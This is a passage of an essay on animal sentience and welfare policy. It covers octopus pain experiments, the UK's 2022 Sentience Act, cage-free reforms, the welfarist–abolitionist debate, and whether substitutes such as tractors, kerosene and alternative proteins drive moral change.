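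Researchers can also test whether an animal later avoids a place where something unpleasant happened to it, a response called conditioned place avoidance. In 2021 the American neurobiologist Robyn Crook published an experiment of this kind on pygmy octopuses. Her tank had a chamber with spotted walls at one end and a chamber with striped walls at the other. Each octopus explored freely for 15 minutes while Crook recorded which chamber it preferred.

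The next day she injected saline into one arm of each octopus and shut the animal for 20 minutes in the chamber it liked less. After a rest, she injected eight octopuses with dilute acetic acid and seven with saline again, and shut each in its favourite chamber. Five or six hours later she let them explore again. The octopuses that had received acid avoided the chamber they used to prefer, while the others hadn't changed their preference. A reflex can't easily explain this, because the animals chose hours after the injection.

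In a second experiment, octopuses spent time in their favourite chamber after an injection of acid or saline into an arm. Crook then injected lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, at the same spot and moved them to the other chamber. The octopuses given acid came to prefer the lidocaine chamber, but those given saline did not, so the drug wasn't attractive in itself. All the octopuses that received acid without lidocaine also used their beaks to strip a little skin from the injection site.

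*Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* reports that Schnell and colleagues criticized this second experiment because Crook had no group that received acid and then saline instead of lidocaine. The octopuses might have chosen the second chamber to avoid the one where they had been in pain, whether or not the lidocaine brought relief. The criticism does not affect the first experiment, though its sample of eight octopuses and seven controls was small.

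### Eight criteria for octopuses and crabs

The British government commissioned the 2021 review from a team at the London School of Economics (LSE) led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. The team drew on more than 300 studies and rated how confident they were that each group of animals met eight criteria. The table gives their ratings for four of the ten groups.

| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Lobsters and crayfish | Penaeid shrimps |
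|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect harm | Very high | High | High | High |
| Has brain regions that combine information | Very high | Very high | Very high | Low |
| Has connections between the two | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Painkillers change its responses | High | Very high | Very high | Medium |
| Trades off threats against rewards | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
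| Protects injuries in flexible ways | Very high | Very high | Low | Low |
| Learns associations | Very high | High | Medium | Low |
| Values painkillers when injured | High | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| **Criteria rated high or very high** | **7** | **5** | **3** | **1** |

On the reviewers' approximate scale, meeting seven criteria counts as "very strong" evidence of sentience, five as "strong" and three as "substantial". Even if we ignored Crook's lidocaine result and dropped the last criterion, octopuses would still meet six. A low rating means the evidence is thin, not that the animal probably fails the test. Hardly anyone has studied penaeid shrimps, for example.

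The reviewers nevertheless recommended protecting all cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) and all decapods (crabs, lobsters, shrimps and their relatives). They pointed out that laws covering all vertebrates already generalise from a few well-studied species, such as the laboratory rat.

### How much evidence is enough?

The recommendation was consistent with a rule Birch had proposed in 2017. He argued that the law should protect a whole order of animals, such as the decapods, once sound experiments had found one credible sign of sentience in one of its species. In his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, he called for precautions proportionate to the risk, and for panels of ordinary citizens to help decide what is proportionate.

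Scientists' public declarations have moved in the same direction. The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness of 2012 stated that mammals, birds and some other animals, including octopuses, have the brain structures needed for consciousness, but it didn't mention fish. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness of 2024, which Birch helped to organise, found "at least a realistic possibility" of consciousness in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, and said that ignoring such a possibility would be irresponsible. Hundreds of researchers have signed it, but neither declaration binds any government.

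Sceptics think this standard is too low. The neuroscientist Brian Key argued in 2016 that fish can't feel pain because they have no cerebral cortex, the layered outer part of the brain on which human pain seems to depend. But birds lack a mammal's cortex too, and few people think they feel nothing. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* describes research that found repeated, column-like circuits in the brains of pigeons and barn owls. Wiring similar to the cortex's can therefore arise in a differently organised brain, though this doesn't prove that birds feel pain, let alone that fish do.

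*Designing Brains for Pain* uses older brain experiments to question the evidence that octopuses can feel. A blinded octopus learns within a few trials to push away an object that comes with an electric shock, but after surgeons remove the upper part of its brain, it keeps accepting the object. The operation may have removed the octopus's pain, or only its ability to learn, so learning to avoid a shock is weaker evidence of feeling than it seems.

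How much these doubts should matter depends partly on how much people would lose by being careful. A competent cook can kill a lobster in about ten seconds by splitting it lengthwise, whereas a lobster boiled alive can take several minutes to die. If lobsters feel nothing, splitting them first wastes only ten seconds, so even a small chance that they feel pain is reason enough to do it. A small chance that fish feel pain would be a much weaker reason to close a fishery that people depend on for food.

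### What the 2022 Act does not require

The British law grew out of an argument about Brexit. Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union recognises animals as sentient beings and requires governments to give "full regard" to their welfare, although it also protects religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. According to the UK government's notes on the Act (2022), ministers refused to copy the article into the law on leaving the EU but promised to recognise sentience some other way. They then introduced a bill on animal sentience, which they extended to cephalopods and decapods in November 2021 after receiving Birch's review, according to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021).

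The UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* defines "animal" as any vertebrate except humans, any cephalopod and any decapod, and lets ministers add other invertebrates. Jowitt (2022), in *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, calls the Act's name misleading because the Act covers a list of animals rather than every sentient one.

The Act set up an Animal Sentience Committee, which can report on whether the government has paid proper attention to a policy's effects on animals. A minister must reply within three months, not counting parliamentary recesses, but doesn't have to follow the advice. The Act imposes no duty on people who catch, sell or cook animals. The animal welfare minister said that recognising shellfish as sentient would have "no direct impact" on the industry, according to Surge's *UK declares shellfish sentient but with “no direct impact” on industry*.

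Birch and colleagues had also asked for cephalopods and decapods to count as animals under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, the main cruelty law, which ministers can extend if scientific evidence shows that an animal can suffer. In 2026 Crustacean Compassion was still campaigning for this in *Join the #PodSquad*. The 1986 law on animal experiments covers octopuses but not decapods, an omission PETA UK complains about in *Tell the Government to Close the Loophole*.

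The EU's Directive 2010/63, which is still in force, regulates experiments on live cephalopods but not on decapods. In 2005, the EU's food safety agency advised protecting both, and the European Commission later proposed doing so, but the final text left decapods out.

### Boiling lobsters, farming octopuses

Cooks in England and Wales who boil lobsters alive may already be breaking the law. Slaughter regulations there forbid causing an animal "avoidable" pain while killing it. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) reproduces a letter in which the Animal Law Foundation argues that these rules cover crabs and lobsters, and that the pain of boiling is avoidable because quicker methods exist. Even the industry's trade body accepts that the rules seem to apply (Shellfish Association of Great Britain's *Crustacean Welfare* (2026)).

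In December 2025 the UK government's *Animal welfare strategy for England* promised guidance on existing law, making clear that "live boiling is not an acceptable killing method". The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans* notes that the strategy included neither a ban nor a timetable. Species Unite's campaign page *No Animal Deserves to Be Boiled Alive* overstates the promise by reporting that boiling will be illegal in the UK from 2030. The guidance had still not appeared in July 2026, when the Animal Law Foundation wrote to Welsh ministers asking for something similar.

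New Zealand, Switzerland, Austria and Norway have national rules on crustacean welfare, and New York City councillors have proposed a ban on live boiling in restaurants. The British guidance would be fairly cheap to follow. According to the Shellfish Association, all the major processors already stun crustaceans electrically, and the main supermarkets stopped selling live ones years ago. Fishmongers and restaurants would bear most of the cost. The association also expects the guidance to leave out prawns and shrimps, which people eat in far greater numbers than lobsters.

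Octopus farming has met firmer resistance. Washington became the first American state to ban it, and California followed in 2024. *Colombia Wants to Ban an Industry Before It Starts* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026) describes a Colombian bill that would also ban imports from intensive farms. The bill cites a Mexican operation where 52 per cent of the octopuses died, with 30 per cent attributed to cannibalism. In October 2026 campaigners asked the European Commission for an EU-wide ban (*NGOs call for an EU ban on octopus farming*, 2026).

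The Spanish company Nueva Pescanova planned to farm up to a million octopuses a year in the Canary Islands, but abandoned the project in the summer of 2026. A campaign group announced this as a victory (Ohlemeier, 2026, *Plans for World’s First Commercial Octopus Farm Have been Abandoned*), while the company blamed delays and uncertainty over environmental approval. Campaigners had helped cause those delays, partly by warning about disease and pollution, so evidence of sentience may have mattered less than the planning process. Other projects may follow, since Compassion in World Farming's *Stop octopus farming and the expansion of carnivorous aquaculture* mentions reports of possible farms in Spain, Japan and Mexico.

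### Fish, rats and the price of protection

Evidence that an animal can feel is not enough to change the law. If it were, fish would have had detailed slaughter rules long before anyone worried about octopus farms. Lynne Sneddon and colleagues published the trout experiment in 2003, and many studies followed. Sneddon later found that zebrafish injected with acid would leave a tank with gravel and plants for a bare one if the water there contained a painkiller.

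In Britain, causing farmed fish unnecessary suffering is an offence, a protection that crabs lack. But no law requires farmers to stun fish before slaughter, and The Fish Site reports that up to 77 million die on British farms each year. Lack of evidence can't be the main reason detailed rules have been delayed for thirty years, because the government's own advisers recommended them in 1996, seven years before the trout experiment, and again in 2014. In January 2026, a minister said that the government would consult on such rules, according to Parallel Parliament's *Fish Farming* (2026).

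Rats are an even clearer case. Hardly anyone doubts that they can suffer, yet the US Animal Welfare Act excludes most laboratory rats. Britain's December 2025 animal welfare strategy promises to ban snares, which mainly catch foxes, and to review other traps, but it leaves out the snap traps people use for rats and mice at home.

In March 2026, the Animal Sentience Committee asked ministers to consider banning the sale of glue traps, which are used to catch rats, across the UK. England already bans their use except under licence, but shops can still sell them. In its *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2026), published in September, the UK government saw merit in the idea, but said that ministers should first see how Scotland's new ban worked and that a ban on sales in England would need a new Act.

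How much people would have to give up explains much of this pattern. Banning octopus farms in Washington and California put no existing farm out of business, and pest controllers can replace glue traps with other methods. Stunning farmed fish requires equipment and training, though many farms already do it. Sparing wild fish would cost far more, because fishing fleets catch over a trillion a year, by common estimates, and most die by suffocation, crushing or cutting. Protecting rats from all painful killing would make it harder to keep them out of food stores, and ending their use in laboratories would affect medical research.

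Farmed and wild-caught octopuses make the best comparison because the evidence about their feelings is identical. Washington and California ban octopus farms but allow restaurants to serve wild-caught octopus. Birch and colleagues found that crews in European waters kill cephalopods by clubbing them, slicing their brains, turning their bodies inside out or leaving them to suffocate in net bags. The researchers couldn't recommend any of these methods as humane, and knew of no humane alternative that would work commercially on a large scale.

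The long delay in requiring farmed fish to be stunned probably reflects how little sympathy people have for fish as well as the cost, since stunning is affordable enough that some companies do it without a law. The LSE review made a difference, because the government added crabs and octopuses to its bill only after receiving the review. But ministers chose to commission it, and the change they made in response cost the industry almost nothing.

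## Do welfare reforms lead towards ending animal use or help it last?

Campaigners who oppose the use of animals have argued since the nineteenth century about whether to accept small improvements. In 1898 the National Anti-Vivisection Society, formerly Frances Power Cobbe's Victoria Street Society, voted 29 to 23 that it could ask Parliament for "lesser measures" while keeping total abolition as its ultimate aim. Cobbe left and founded the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, which demanded an immediate end to all animal experiments. She had asked for regulation herself before the 1876 Act disillusioned her.

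The two camps were still divided in 1909, when, as Bates describes, they held rival international congresses in England. The abolitionists were arguably more consistent, since someone who thinks vivisection is wrong has no obvious reason to tolerate any of it. The gradualists replied that demanding a total ban was likely to achieve nothing. Neither camp achieved much. Parliament rejected the bills to protect dogs and never came close to a total ban, so we can't tell from this episode which strategy works better.

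Today the argument is mostly about farms. Welfarism is the view that using animals can be acceptable if people reduce the animals' suffering. Abolitionism is the view that people shouldn't own or use animals, however well the animals are treated. Many campaigners hope for abolition eventually but work for larger cages in the meantime, so a person's beliefs about animals don't determine which strategy they will choose.

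### Singer, Regan, Francione and Garner

Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) rests on equal consideration of interests, the principle that similar interests deserve the same weight whoever has them. The principle doesn't forbid all use of animals, and it favors moving a hen from a cage to a barn if she suffers less there. Singer has supported many such reforms while urging people to stop eating factory-farmed food.

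In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Tom Regan argued that all "subjects of a life", beings with beliefs, desires, memories and a welfare of their own, have equal inherent value and therefore have rights. So he wanted empty cages rather than larger ones. But believing in animal rights doesn't by itself rule out supporting welfare reforms. Someone who thinks a prisoner is innocent can demand his release and also ask that he be given a blanket.

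Gary Francione, a law professor, objects to campaigning for welfare reforms, at least when campaigners present them as progress towards ending animal use. In *Rain Without Thunder* (1996), he argued that animals are legally property, so their owners will usually accept only the reforms that cost them little or make their business more efficient. In his view, campaigners then praise these reforms, which reassures uneasy consumers, who keep buying animal products. Francione wants campaigners to promote veganism instead.

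*Why Banning Cages Isn't Ending Confinement* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2025) applies much the same argument to British plans to phase out hen cages and farrowing crates, which hold sows almost still while they give birth and nurse. The newsletter accepts that the reforms would change how millions of animals live, but argues that they would stabilise an industry under pressure.

Robert Garner, a political scientist, debated Francione in their joint book *The Animal Rights Debate* (2010). Garner thinks animals have a right not to suffer at human hands, but that their interest in staying alive is usually weaker than a person's and that being used doesn't necessarily harm them. He also thinks reform is the better political strategy, because most people eat meat and won't soon vote to abolish animal farming, but many will vote against a painful practice. When they do, they accept that an animal's interests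 can override a farmer's profit.

Garner and Francione disagree partly about how moral change happens. Garner expects people who have made one concession to find the next easier, while Francione expects them to feel that they have done enough.

Both sides appeal to the history of slavery, but it doesn't help either side very much. Britain told its colonies in 1823 to treat enslaved people less harshly, and ten years later it abolished slavery in most of them. That sequence is consistent with reform leading to abolition, but the colonial assemblies resisted the 1823 measures, and their resistance helped persuade campaigners to stop asking for gradual change. Enslaved people also rebelled, most famously in Jamaica in 1831, and farmed animals can't organize a rebellion.

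### What each side should expect to see

If Francione is right, sales should stay level or rise after a reform, and the public should lose interest in further limits. If Garner is right, people who have banned one practice should be more willing to ban another. Many reformers also expect higher costs to reduce sales.

The industry's reaction is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies that fight a reform probably expect it to hurt them, but it could cost them money now and still protect their reputation for decades.

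### The cage-free pledges

The campaign against caged eggs is the largest test of welfare reform so far. From about 2015, campaign groups pressed supermarkets, restaurants and food manufacturers to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and threatened them with bad publicity if they refused. Companies around the world have since made more than 2,000 pledges to stop. McDonald's made one for its American restaurants in 2015 and met it in early 2024, nearly two years ahead of schedule. But in 2022 Kroger, a large supermarket chain, replaced its promise to sell only cage-free eggs with a target of about 70 per cent by 2030.

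The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition behind many of these campaigns, reported in 2024 that companies had met 89 per cent of the pledges due by the end of 2023. A small hotel group's pledge counts the same as a supermarket chain's in that figure, and the coalition has an interest in showing that its campaigns work.

Progress looks smaller when measured by the number of hens. The US Department of Agriculture has estimated that about 70 per cent of American laying hens would have to be cage-free for companies to keep all their pledges. The cage-free share rose from under 10 per cent in 2015 to about 40 per cent in 2024. That is still a large increase for a decade, though state laws caused part of it.

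A cage-free hen may never go outdoors, and she shares her shed with thousands of others. But Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Wladimir Alonso estimated in *Quantifying Pain in Laying Hens* (2021) that moving a hen from a standard battery cage to an indoor aviary spares her at least 275 hours of disabling pain over her laying life. The number is rough because they had to judge how long each injury or frustration lasts and how much it hurts, but the move probably does reduce her pain.

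Pledges about chickens raised for meat have fared worse. In 2024 KFC dropped its promise to stop using fast-growing breeds in Britain by 2026. Meeting all the standards in such pledges would raise the cost of a kilogram of meat by 37.5 per cent, according to a study for the European poultry industry. That is far more than removing cages adds to the price of an egg. The industry had a reason to choose high estimates, but slower-growing birds do eat more feed.

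HERBIVORE CLUB argues that slower-growing breeds would also mean breeding and killing more birds to produce the same amount of meat. That would be true if farmers slaughtered them at a lower weight. If farmers instead keep the birds longer so that they reach the usual weight, the number killed stays the same, but more birds are alive on any given day.

### Prices and appetite

California offers the best evidence about prices. Its voters approved a confinement law in 2008, and from 2015 shops could sell only eggs that met the new rules. Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk (2018) compared California with an estimate of what would have happened there without the rules. Egg prices were about 33 per cent higher at first, but by 2016 the difference had fallen to about 9 per cent. California's flock was about 35 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been, largely because farmers in other states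 supplied more of the eggs.

People don't cut back on eggs much when prices rise. A review of American studies by Tatiana Andreyeva and colleagues (2010) found that a 1 per cent price increase reduces egg purchases by about 0.27 per cent on average. A lasting 9 per cent increase would therefore reduce them by about 2.4 per cent. Reformers are right that sales fall, but most of the benefit to hens comes from better conditions.

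Pork buyers respond more to price. Economists at the Department of Agriculture found that prices of the affected cuts rose by about 20 per cent in California after stricter pork rules took effect in 2023. Andreyeva and colleagues estimate a price elasticity of 0.72 for pork, which implies a drop in purchases of around 14 per cent. But as with beef, replacing even a small part of that pork with chicken would raise the number of animals killed, since one pig yields as much meat as roughly 50 chickens.

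### Do reforms make people complacent?

Jamie Harris, Ali Ladak and Maya Mathur (2022) tested Francione's charge most directly, in an experiment on 1,520 Americans. Some participants read about current farming practices, others read about welfare reforms, and a control group read about something unrelated. Reading about current practices made people slightly more opposed to animal farming than the control group. Those who read about reforms didn't differ significantly from either other group. If reforms make people complacent, or eager for more, the effect of a single reading was too small to detect, though years of seeing cheerful packaging on animal products might have a larger one.

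Evidence from food purchases is mixed. Lusk (2010) found that as newspapers covered California's 2008 campaign, shoppers in the San Francisco area bought more cage-free and organic eggs and fewer of other kinds. Francione could fairly point out that these shoppers switched to different eggs instead of giving up eggs. But Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk (2011) studied American meat purchases over about a decade and found that news coverage of animal welfare reduced demand for pork and poultry, with the money going mainly to foods other than meat. Reform campaigns generate a lot of that coverage, so they may put some people off meat even when the reforms reassure others.

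Labels could reassure people for longer than a news story does. Eric Anderson and Lisa Feldman Barrett (2016) gave people identical samples of meat with different descriptions. They enjoyed the meat less, and ate less of it, when the description said it came from a factory farm rather than a humane one. This suggests that believing an animal lived well removes a reason to eat less meat. But most meat in shops doesn't mention factory farming, so the practical question is whether people eat more meat when it has a humane label than when it has no description.

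Hank Rothgerber (2015) surveyed people who try to eat only humanely raised meat. They reported breaking their rule more often than vegetarians did, and feeling less guilty about it. Some might have been vegetarians if humane meat hadn't existed, while others might have eaten whatever meat was cheapest. A survey can't separate these groups. There is also no good evidence that humane labels have increased the total amount of meat a country eats. A supermarket could test this by adding labels in randomly chosen branches and comparing total sales of meat and of plant-based food with those in its other branches.

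### What voters accept and refuse

Ballot measures test support better than polls do, because the result becomes law.

| Vote | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 | Give hens, sows and veal calves room to turn round and stretch | 63% |
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Ban close confinement and the sale of most products from it | 78% |
| California, 2018 | Set stricter space rules and ban sales of products that break them | 63% |
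| Switzerland, 2022 | End factory farming within 25 years, with equivalent rules for imports | 37% |
| Denver, 2024 | Ban slaughterhouses in the city | 36% |
| Sonoma County, California, 2024 | Phase out large animal farms | 15% |

California's two votes are some evidence against the idea that welfare reforms make people complacent. Ten years after passing their first confinement law, Californians approved a stricter one by almost the same margin. But the electorate had changed and the measures were worded differently, so a small effect in either direction might not show up in the results.

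The Swiss vote fits Francione's theory better. Switzerland had effectively banned battery cages since 1992, and its government opposed the 2022 proposal partly on the grounds that the country already had some of the world's strictest animal welfare laws. Earlier reforms gave opponents an argument against going further. But they may also have made the proposal conceivable, since few countries have held a national vote on factory farming.

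Voters seem to care a good deal about whether a broad ban would put their neighbours out of work. Denver voters rejected a measure that would have closed one lamb slaughterhouse with about 160 workers, and Sonoma voters rejected one that threatened farms many of them knew. In the same election, about 60 per cent of voters in Berkeley, which had no factory farms, approved a ban on them.

Oregon's campaigners asked for much more. Initiative Petition 28 would have banned killing or harming animals with almost no exceptions, including in hunting, fishing, livestock farming and animal research (Shumway, *Oregon’s IP 28 won’t be on November ballots*, 2026). Portland-based vegan advocates led the campaign, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Controversial Oregon Animal Rights Initiative Might not Make the Ballot* (2026). The petition lacked enough valid signatures to reach the November 2026 ballot.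 Opponents are now trying to put a constitutional right to hunt and ranch before Oregon's voters in 2028 (KLCC, *Amendment to add right to hunt and ranch*, 2026). If they succeed, a campaign for abolition will have helped to make animal use harder to restrict. Abolitionists could reply that, unlike votes on cage sizes, the petition got people talking about whether to use animals at all.

### Europe's promise to end cages

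A 1999 European Union law banned standard battery cages from 2012. Many farmers replaced them with "enriched" or "colony" cages, which have a nest, a perch and at least 750 square centimetres per hen, a little more than a sheet of A4 paper.

In 2018 campaigners registered a European citizens' initiative called End the Cage Age. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, must respond to such an initiative if a million people sign it, and about 1.4 million did. On 30 June 2021 the Commission announced that by the end of 2023 it would propose a ban on cages for every kind of farmed animal in the initiative.

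The Commission missed the date. When the organisers asked for a new date, it replied in February 2024 that it still intended to act but needed more time to prepare and to consult farmers. The organisers sued the next month. On 25 November 2026, the General Court of the European Union ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to publish a new timeline (*European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'*, 2026). The court rejected the organisers' separate claim to see the Commission's file. Either side can appeal on points of law.

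The ruling doesn't require a ban. The Commission must publish a timeline only while it still intends to act, so it could escape that duty by abandoning the plan. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) also warns that the Commission may now avoid giving dates when it answers future petitions.

By then the Commission had returned to the subject. Its livestock strategy of 7 July 2026 promised proposals for laying hens and meat chickens by the end of 2026 and for pigs by July 2027. There is still no timetable for rabbits, calves, ducks, geese or quail, as reported in Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026), although the petition covered them too. The Commission's work programme for 2027, published in November, didn't mention the promised revisions.

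FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports that a leaked draft law for poultry would require new or refurbished egg farms to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect and give existing farms 12 years. If the law took effect in 2028, the last cages would go in 2040, 22 years after the petition began. The draft would also end the routine killing of male chicks, about 330 million a year, after five years for most hatcheries. Imported poultry products would have to meet comparable standards. The Commission is expected to present the proposal on 9 December 2026 and may still change it.

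About 135 million EU hens, or 34.5 per cent of the flock, were in cages in 2025. Farmers usually replace a laying hen after about a year and a half, so a cage could hold eight successive flocks in 12 years. If the number of cages fell steadily to zero over that time, roughly 540 million more hens would live in them. In *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'* (Apelblat, 2026), the campaigner Olga Kikou asks what such a timetable would mean for sows, when almost two-thirds of the egg industry has already stopped using cages. Over 90 per cent of sows give birth in cages.

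The European record gives each theory some support. People who won a ban on one kind of cage then demanded a ban on all cages, as Garner would expect. But farmers used a slightly better cage in the years after the first ban, and the second ban may take until 2040. HERBIVORE CLUB treats the switch to colony cages as proof that reform only redesigns confinement. That seems too strong, because many European hens no longer live in any cage.

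### Britain's plan and the American counter-attack

Britain's December 2025 animal welfare strategy proposed phasing out colony cages, which still hold about a fifth of England's hens, and moving away from farrowing crates. FarmingUK reports a planned deadline of January 2032 for colony cages, with a ban on installing new ones from January 2027, but ministers have not finalised the rules. On that schedule, Britain could phase out the cages eight years before the EU. British egg farmers worry about having to compete in the meantime with cheaper imported eggs from caged hens.

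In the United States, the pork industry has tried to undo reforms that voters passed. California's 2018 law, Proposition 12, applies to all pork sold in the state, so it affects producers in Iowa who never voted on it. Pork producers sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023. Their allies in Congress then proposed the Save Our Bacon Act, which would stop states from imposing such rules on farmers in other states.

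The House of Representatives passed a farm bill in 2026 with nearly identical wording, according to the campaign page *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*. Nearly 150 pork producers lobbied in Washington that September. *Pig Farmers from 24 States Press Lawmakers for Prop. 12 Solution* (Guza, 2026) reports their complaint that conflicting state laws create uncertainty that family farms can't handle. The complaint is reasonable, since a farmer who sells across the country may have to meet several standards at once. A single national standard would also solve that problem, but the bill didn't include one.

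Negotiators left the override out of the agreed farm bill text, released on 6 December 2026. Humane World Action Fund's *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026) calls this the fifth failed attempt since 2008 and says that 14 other states have similar laws. Congress had not yet passed the bill. Cameron's *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* gives a deadline of 11 December.

Part of the industry has spent years trying to undo reform, which is some evidence against the claim that reform serves the industry. But Humane World Action Fund also counts more than 5,300 farmers and producers among the opponents of the override. Some had paid to convert their barns and would lose their advantage if cheaper pork from crated sows returned to California. Reform gives such farmers a reason to defend animal welfare rules and a stake in people continuing to eat pork.

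### When a reform closes an industry

Stricter welfare rules have occasionally ended a use of animals. In 2017 Germany passed a law that, after a transition period, required fur farms to give each mink water to swim in and far more space. The farms couldn't do this at a profit, and the last one closed in 2019, without anyone having to persuade legislators that keeping mink is always wrong.

Germany had only a few fur farms left by then, and shops could still sell imported fur, so the law ended production in Germany without ending demand. Egg farming is much larger, and the planned reforms are much cheaper to meet. According to a leaked Commission estimate, its rules on cages and male chicks would raise egg prices by about 0.53 per cent. If Europeans respond to prices as Americans do, they would buy about one fewer egg in every 700.

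## Does moral change wait for a substitute?

German shoppers could do without German mink because they could still buy imported fur or an equally warm synthetic coat. Eggs and meat are harder to replace. Many investors and some campaigners have therefore concluded that new products will spare more animals than moral argument will.

The strong claim is that people stop using animals for some purpose only once an alternative is as good and as cheap. The weak claim is that alternatives just make it easier for people to act on concern they already have. Supporters of the strong claim often also assume that a good, cheap alternative is enough to end the use, which doesn't follow. If a country gave up an animal product without a good replacement, that would be evidence against the strong claim. Evidence against the added assumption would be a good, cheap replacement that most people ignored.

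"As good" also needs some measure other than sales. Otherwise, whenever people keep using an animal, a defender of the claim can say the alternative must have been worse.

### Tractors and horses

Working horses are the best example of technology replacing animals with little moral pressure. American farms had about 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and about 3 million in 1960. Over roughly the same period, the number of tractors rose from about 250,000 to more than 4 million. A horse eats whether or not it works, and around 1915 roughly a quarter of harvested cropland grew feed for horses and mules. Henry Bergh and his successors had spent decades trying to make drivers treat horses better, but hardly anyone had campaigned to end horse work.

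The change did little for the horses alive at the time, many of which went to slaughter, some for canned dog food. It also did not reach places where the machines cost too much. Charities estimate that about 100 million horses, donkeys and mules still work, mostly in poorer countries.

### Kerosene and whales

In the early nineteenth century, whalers supplied oil for lamps and machinery. The American catch had already been falling for about two decades when kerosene lamps spread in the 1860s, although a popular story says that cheap kerosene saved the whales after drillers struck oil in Pennsylvania in 1859. Messinger and Trembath, in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, give much of the credit to coal gas, an earlier fossil fuel that cities used for street lighting. *Whale blubber and horse manure* instead attributes the decline to a shortage of whales, because oil production fell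 about a decade before the fleet reached its largest size. The American Civil War then kept many whaling ships in port. Kerosene probably did more to prevent the trade's recovery than to start its decline.

The killing then grew far beyond its old level. Engines and explosive harpoons let crews catch fast whales in remote seas, and factories found new uses for the oil in margarine, lubricants and cosmetics. *Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) counts nearly 2.9 million large whales killed in the twentieth century, roughly 700,000 of them in the 1960s, the worst decade. The sociologist Richard York argued in a 2017 essay, described by the environmental website Resilience, that petroleum did not save the whales, because it replaced whale oil in lamps but then powered the ships that hunted whales for other products.

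International rules did little to limit whaling at first. Catches rose after the 1946 whaling convention. Rocha and colleagues find that the Soviet Union failed to report 178,811 of the 534,204 whales it killed.

Messinger and Trembath argue that regulation worked only after chemists had replaced sperm whale oil in industrial lubricants. They quote engineers at a 1971 conference who said that suitable replacements were available, though one speaker thought few of them matched all of the oil's qualities. The United States passed its main marine mammal law in 1972. But Messinger and Trembath leave out that the American government had listed sperm whales as endangered in 1970, which restricted imports of the oil and gave the engineers a legal reason to find replacements before the conference. Research on synthetic versions went back to the 1930s, so the restriction probably hastened a change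 that was already technically possible.

The 1982 vote to halt commercial whaling still depended on political campaigning. Campaigners recruited countries to the whaling commission, and most countries that voted for the halt had no whaling industry to lose. Australia closed its last whaling station in 1978, banned whaling the next year and became one of its leading opponents. The halt took effect in the 1985–86 season, and Our World in Data notes that the commission's catch records since then include no blue or right whales. Japan kept hunting other whale species, although other meat was widely available there.

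### Fur, and who needs the substitute

Governments have banned fur farming while people were still buying fur. Britain did so in 2000 on grounds of public morality, and Norway's ban took full effect in 2025. Poland, one of the world's largest producers, passed a law in 2025 requiring its fur farms to close by the end of 2033. Israel and California have banned most sales of new fur.

Whether these bans count against the strong claim depends on whose needs matter. Synthetic coats have been warm and cheap for decades, but someone who wants real mink as a luxury doesn't think they are as good. Most voters don't wear fur, so they don't need a replacement. Similarly, the British Parliament banned bull-baiting in 1835 without offering the spectators anything in its place. A ban can evidently pass without satisfying the people who use the animals, as long as they are few or have little power. Meat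 is different because most voters eat it.

### Did Britain wait for a substitute for slavery?

The abolition of slavery is the most famous test of whether people will give up something profitable for moral reasons. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery once its Caribbean colonies had lost much of their economic value. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still thriving when Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807.

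The costs of abolition support Drescher's view. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that Britain's sixty-year campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it an average of 1.8 per cent of national income a year. The government also borrowed heavily to pay slave owners £20 million in compensation after 1833, about 40 per cent of a year's public spending. Some abolitionists had predicted that free labour would be cheaper, but Jamaica's sugar output fell sharply after emancipation. Britain's example is therefore strong evidence that moral change can happen without an equally cheap substitute.

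But Britain would pay only so much to oppose slavery. Its mills kept buying cotton grown by enslaved Americans, and in 1846 Parliament began removing the tariffs that had kept slave-grown sugar out of the British market. This fits the weak claim, because British people opposed slavery less when avoiding its products would have cost them more.

The comparison with animals is limited. Formerly enslaved people, such as Olaudah Equiano, published accounts of their lives and campaigned in person. People who gained their freedom could also defend it. Few British voters owned slaves, so most could support abolition without changing how they lived.

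### Three ways to replace meat and milk

Plant-based meat usually starts with protein from soya or peas. A machine called an extruder heats the protein with water under pressure and pushes it through a cooling channel, which lines it up into fibres like those of muscle. Manufacturers then add fats, binders and flavourings.

Precision fermentation uses microbes to make a specific animal protein. Scientists insert the gene for the protein into yeast or another microbe, feed the microbe sugar in a tank and filter out the protein. Cheesemakers have relied on this method for decades. They used to get rennet, which curdles milk, from calves' stomachs, but most cheese made in the United States has used an enzyme made by microbes since regulators approved it in 1990. Cheesemakers switched mainly because the enzyme was cheaper and its supply more reliable, not out of sympathy for calves. The American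 company New Culture uses fermentation to make casein, the main protein in cheese, and California has approved its mozzarella, according to Protein Report's *Upside Foods launches cell-cultured chicken in California restaurants* (2026).

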